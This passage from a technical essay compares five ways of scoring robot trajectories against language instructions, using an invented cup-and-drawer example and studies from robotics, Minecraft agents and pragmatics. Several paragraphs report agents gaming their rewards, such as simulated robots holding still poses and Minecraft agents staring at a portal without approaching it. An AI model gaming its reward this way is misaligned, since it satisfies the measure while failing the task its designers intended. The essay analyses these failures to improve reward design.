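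Maximising a score can also lead to very small movements, as happened in skill discovery. Methods like Eysenbach and colleagues' reward a robot for making its skill's code, z, easy to guess from its state. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that the robot can maximise this reward with tiny differences between states, as long as the network guessing z can detect them.

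With 20 equally likely codes, the maximum reward is log 20, or 3.00 nats per step. The robot could learn to run in 20 directions, or it could stand still and hold one joint at 20 slightly different angles. If the network gives the right code a probability of 0.95 when the robot runs and 0.999 when it stands still, the rewards are 2.94 and 2.995. Standing still earns more because its code is easier to predict, and it is also much easier to learn.

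Here the code can be inferred almost perfectly from each pose, unlike in the Jensen argument for idling, where a still robot gives no information about its instruction. Subtracting the prior doesn't help, because the reward is already a pointwise mutual information (PMI), which includes that subtraction.

Park and colleagues found this behaviour in simulated robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Eysenbach and colleagues' method learned postures instead of ways to walk. On both Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the trained robots ended up closer to their starting states than robots taking random actions. When a second controller used the learned skills on a hurdle-jumping task, it did worse after two million episodes of skill training than after 500,000.

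Park and colleagues' alternative rewards the robot for changing its state in a direction that matches the code:

reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and φ is a learned function that turns a state into a list of numbers. The condition prevents φ from magnifying small movements, so the robot can earn a large reward only by making a large change. With this reward, Ant learned to travel far in almost every direction. But the condition makes less sense for camera images, where a large change in pixels may be meaningless. It also doesn't suit a task like threading a needle, where a robot shouldn't get more reward for moving further.

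Another remedy is to choose the second network's inputs. If it receives only the robot's position, the robot has to move for the network to identify its skill. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a more selective method, DUSDi, which rewards information about the code in chosen variables and penalises it in the others. For an instruction about a drawer, the equivalent would be to score changes in the drawer's position and ignore the robot's posture.

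Instruction scoring with a frozen model is less exposed to this problem. In skill discovery, the codes have no meaning at first, and the second network learns alongside the robot, so a slightly bent knee can come to stand for code 7. A frozen model already associates "open the drawer" with certain kinds of video, and training the robot can't change that association to include a bent elbow. This protection disappears if the scoring model keeps training on the robot's trajectories paired with the instructions it received.

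## Five scoring rules compared on one small example

A single invented example shows how the faults interact, and where a correction for one of them makes another worse. A robot stands at a table that has a cup on it and a drawer at each end. The scoring model considers three instructions, among others:

- A is "move the cup", with 3 tokens and a prior of 0.20.
- B is "put the cup in the left drawer", with 7 tokens and a prior of 0.01.
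- C is "wipe the table", with 3 tokens and a prior of 0.10.

The robot might do one of four things, and the scoring model gives the instructions these probabilities:

| Trajectory | A: move the cup | B: put it in the left drawer | C: wipe the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Lifts the cup and sets it down elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Puts the cup in the left drawer | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
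| Wipes the table | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.40 |

The remaining probability in each row is on other wordings, such as "shift the cup" or "put the cup away". Idling reveals nothing about the task, so its row is the same as the priors.

### The scores

The raw score, the per-token average and PMI follow directly from these figures. The contrastive score divides each probability by its prior, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over the listed instructions:

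contrastive score of g = [p(g | τ) / p(g)] ÷ [sum of p(g′ | τ) / p(g′) over A, B and C]

For the drawer trajectory, the three ratios are 0.75, 12 and 0.1, so A gets 0.75 / 12.85, or 0.06.

The completion question needs answers of its own, which are also invented. The last column gives the probability of "True".

| Instruction | Trajectory | Raw score | Per-token average | PMI | Contrastive | Completion |
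|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: move | Idles | −1.61 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| | Lifts cup | −0.69 | −0.23 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| | Cup in drawer | −1.90 | −0.63 | −0.29 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| | Wipes table | −3.91 | −1.30 | −2.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B: drawer | Idles | −4.61 | −0.66 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| | Lifts cup | −3.91 | −0.56 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| | Cup in drawer | −2.12 | −0.30 | 2.48 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
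| | Wipes table | −6.91 | −0.99 | −2.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C: wipe | Idles | −2.30 | −0.77 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| | Lifts cup | −4.61 | −1.54 | −2.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | Cup in drawer | −4.61 | −1.54 | −2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | Wipes table | −0.92 | −0.31 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

### Comparing different instructions

Idling under A has a higher raw score (−1.61) than complete success under B (−2.12). PMI reverses the order, with 0 for idling and 2.48 for success. The contrastive score also reverses it, with 0.33 for idling and 0.93 for success.

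The per-token average also correctly scores success (−0.30) above idling (−0.54), but only because B is long. If B were "stow the cup", with three tokens and the same probabilities, success would average −0.71 and score below idling.

PMI also has a weakness. Lifting the cup and putting it back on the table scores 0.69 under B, although the cup never reaches a drawer. Full success under A scores only 0.92, because the maximum PMI is low for common instructions. A threshold that accepts success at the common task and rejects failure at the rare one must fall in the 0.22-nat gap between these scores. The completion question leaves a much wider gap, between 0.05 and 0.95, but only because the example assumes a model that answers it well.

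### The cup in the drawer

Suppose the instruction is "move the cup" and the robot puts the cup in the left drawer. This trajectory follows the instruction but scores lower than idling on the raw score (−1.90 vs. −1.61), the average (−0.63 vs. −0.54) and PMI (−0.29 vs. 0). These three rules always rank trajectories in the same order when the instruction is fixed.

The contrastive score gives the drawer trajectory 0.06 and idling 0.33, so the drawer trajectory trails by 1.74 nats instead of 0.29. By Bayes' rule, p(g | τ) / p(g) equals p(τ | g) / p(τ), and p(τ) cancels when the scores are rescaled. The contrastive score is therefore the probability each instruction would have if A, B and C were the only instructions and were equally common. In the original figures, A is 20 times as common as B, which partly offsets B's much more precise description of the behaviour. When the instructions are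 equally common, B gets nearly all the probability.

Rescaling the probabilities without dividing by the priors would give the drawer trajectory a score of 0.54 and idling 0.65 under A, a smaller gap. But success under B would score only 0.43, so idling under A would beat it again.

The completion question avoids this problem. A consistent model must give A at least as high a probability as B here, because a robot that has put the cup in the drawer has also moved it.

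### What the list of alternatives decides

The contrastive score depends on which instructions are on the list. These are the scores under A for the same four trajectories with different lists:

| Listed instructions | Idles | Lifts cup | Cup in drawer | Wipes table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
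| A, B, C and "shift the cup" | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Dropping B raises the drawer trajectory's score from 0.06 to 0.88, well above idling. Dropping C instead makes wiping the table score as high as idling and almost as high as moving the cup, because nothing left on the list describes wiping. The last row adds a paraphrase of A with the same PMI as A for every trajectory. This lowers the score for lifting the cup from 0.54 to 0.35, so using a list reintroduces the competition between wordings that PMI removes.

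In practice, researchers have got good results by choosing alternatives that share objects. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained agents in the video game Minecraft with a model that matches video to text. For "shear a sheep", the alternatives included "hunt a sheep" and "milk a cow". A sheep in view fits both shearing and hunting, so it does little to favour one over the other.

The reward at each step was

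max(P − 1/N, 0)

where P is the instruction's share of the probability and N is the number of instructions on the list. An uninformative view gives each instruction a share of about 1/N, so it earns nothing. In the cup example, this would give lifting the cup 0.21 under A, and both idling and the drawer trajectory 0. The agent would no longer lose by using the drawer, but it would gain nothing either.

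Subtracting 1/N mattered a great deal:

| Task | Success with P − 1/N | Success with P alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% |
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% |

The result for milking varied widely between runs, but the direction was the same on all four tasks. A likely reason is that P alone rewards the agent at every step for doing nothing in particular. In the sheep hunt, an episode ended as soon as the agent killed any animal, so finishing the task would have ended those rewards. Fan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

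They did find that rewarding P could teach the agent to stare at a stationary target, such as a portal, without going closer. For such tasks, they instead rewarded the change in P from one step to the next. On the animal tasks, though, that reward did about as badly as P alone. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) keeps the formula with 1/N and adds the game's own reward where there is one.

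A contrastive score has also worked as the only reward. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a model that measures how similar an image is to a text. They converted its similarity scores into probabilities over a list of goals, and gave the agent a reward of 1 when the right goal's probability passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. They drew the alternatives at random from the known tasks and kept them fixed throughout training, so the same image always received the same reward. In a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, the true success measure rose along with the reward. Within their training budget, they saw no reward hacking, where the reward keeps rising while real performance falls.

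That is encouraging, but some of these tasks made it easy to choose the alternatives. One set consisted of opening one of ten common apps, and a screen that shows Gmail doesn't also show the calculator. "Move the cup" and "put the cup in the left drawer" overlap, since putting the cup in the drawer also moves it, so the result is weak evidence for instructions like these.

Contrast can cause the same trouble when applied to completion answers. Chen and colleagues scored videos of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions, then rescaled the table until every row and column added up to 1. The right instruction got 0.42 on average with their 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.05 by chance and 0.15 for the trained reward model Robometer. This is good evidence that the answers depend on the instruction. But after such rescaling, a video that completes two instructions can't score close to 1 for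 both. Rescaling the drawer trajectory's row alone would turn its 0.93 and 0.90 into roughly 0.5 each.

### Is the low score an error?

One argument for marking down the drawer trajectory under A is that a user who wanted the cup in the left drawer could have said so. The 2017 pragmatic listener from Fried and colleagues makes the same inference when it interprets an instruction to move a figure "to orange's other side". It rejects a position that barely fits, because a speaker would more naturally have described that position as "to the left of blue".

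How strong the inference should be depends on what people say. Dionne and Coppock (2022), in *Complexity vs. salience of alternatives in implicature*, asked people to describe a tattoo on a finger or toe, then asked others which of two pictures a general description referred to. All the English speakers described the thumb specifically, and when others read that a woman had a tattoo on her "finger", 74% chose the ring finger over the thumb. In Spanish, where only 65% described the thumb specifically, 49% chose the ring finger. The link isn't perfect, since 88% of Russian speakers described the thumb specifically but Russian readers showed no clear preference. But across the five languages, a model based on how often people used each description predicted the choices better than one based on how complex the descriptions were.

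The same reasoning applies to the cup. Suppose 30% of people who want it moved want it in the left drawer. The other 70% want it elsewhere on the table, and they all say "move the cup". If 90% of the drawer group also say just "move the cup", then 28% of the people who say it want the drawer. If only 10% of the drawer group say it, then 4% do.

People probably often give short instructions for detailed wishes. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) assumes that long instructions take effort, so people mention only a few important steps of their plan. The paper's assistant considers possible plans, uses a language model to estimate how likely each plan is to produce the instruction, and combines this with the user's actions so far. If the user has set out three plates and asks for "the forks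 and knives", the assistant has to infer how many to bring. In tests in two simulated settings, it was more accurate and more helpful than a system that followed instructions literally. By the same logic, a user who has just opened the left drawer and says "move the cup" may well want the cup in that drawer.

The contrastive score handles such habits badly, because a specific description beats a general one even if speakers often leave out the detail. Take the case where 28% of people who say "move the cup" want the drawer, and assume that everyone who says B does. If agents do what people want and the list contains only A and B, the drawer trajectory scores 0.28 / 1.28, or 0.22, for A, which is still below the 0.50 for idling.

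Experiments on human language also suggest how to choose the list. Peloquin and Frank (2016), in *Determining the alternatives for scalar implicature*, modelled how people interpret words such as "good" in restaurant reviews. When the model used only the standard pair of words for each scale, such as "good" and "excellent", its predictions correlated with people's interpretations at 0.54. With five words per scale, most of them taken from what people said they might have used instead, the correlation was 0.88. One could likewise ask users what else they would have said about the cup. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, found that people's expectations of unspoken alternatives predict differences between word scales only if those expectations are measured over meanings rather than exact words. This is a reason to treat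 "shift the cup" as another form of A rather than a rival to it.

A wrong list can do real harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) simulated robots that learn a person's preferences from demonstrations but are wrong about what the person could have demonstrated. Often this error made no difference to what the robot did, but in the worst cases the robot concluded nearly the opposite of the truth. If the user doesn't know that the drawer exists, the robot can't infer anything from their not mentioning it.

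When it is unclear how carefully someone chose their signal, there is an argument for reading it literally. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared the mistake of reading a teacher's informative choices as ordinary behaviour with the mistake of reading ordinary behaviour as a lesson. In their example, a robot sees someone walk on the pavement and has to decide whether the grass is off limits. If people who may use the grass choose either surface at random, walking on the pavement is weak evidence that the grass is off limits. A robot that expects a deliberate lesson would conclude that it is. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about cooperation, the second mistake is never better than the first. In data from 60 people, the literal robot was slightly more accurate even when people were trying to teach, but the difference wasn't significant. People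 gave these demonstrations in a grid of coloured tiles, so the results support a literal reading of instructions only by analogy.

These considerations may justify scoring the drawer trajectory below lifting the cup and setting it down elsewhere, but they don't justify scoring it below idling, because hardly anyone who says "move the cup" wants it left where it is. Idling gets 0.20 only because it leaves the prior unchanged. If the score instead measured how likely a speaker would be to say "move the cup" to get a given behaviour, idling would score very low.

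So the ranking is wrong for most purposes, except when the wrong move would be worse than none, for example if the user is about to reach for the cup and the robot has hidden it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues handle such cases separately, by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals the user might have. An instruction's probability contains no information about those costs.

### What each rule removes and leaves

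| Rule | Fault it removes | What it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | Token probabilities | A bias towards common and short instructions, and idling above some successful attempts |
| Per-token average | The penalty for long instructions, though it often over-corrects | A token count | The bias towards common wordings, a weaker signal from the decisive word, and the same ranking as the raw score under one instruction |
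| PMI | The head start of common instructions, and most competition between paraphrases | A good estimate of the prior | Less room for common instructions to gain, and the drawer trajectory below idling |
| Contrastive score | Cues that fit every listed instruction equally well, such as objects in view | Plausible alternatives that differ in meaning and don't overlap | A penalty when a more specific alternative fits, and blindness to mistakes that no alternative describes |
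| Completion question | The instruction's prior and length, and competition between true descriptions | A model that can recognise success, a suitable prompt, and known failures for setting a threshold | Missed details, a tendency to answer "True" too often, and little preference between ways of doing the task |
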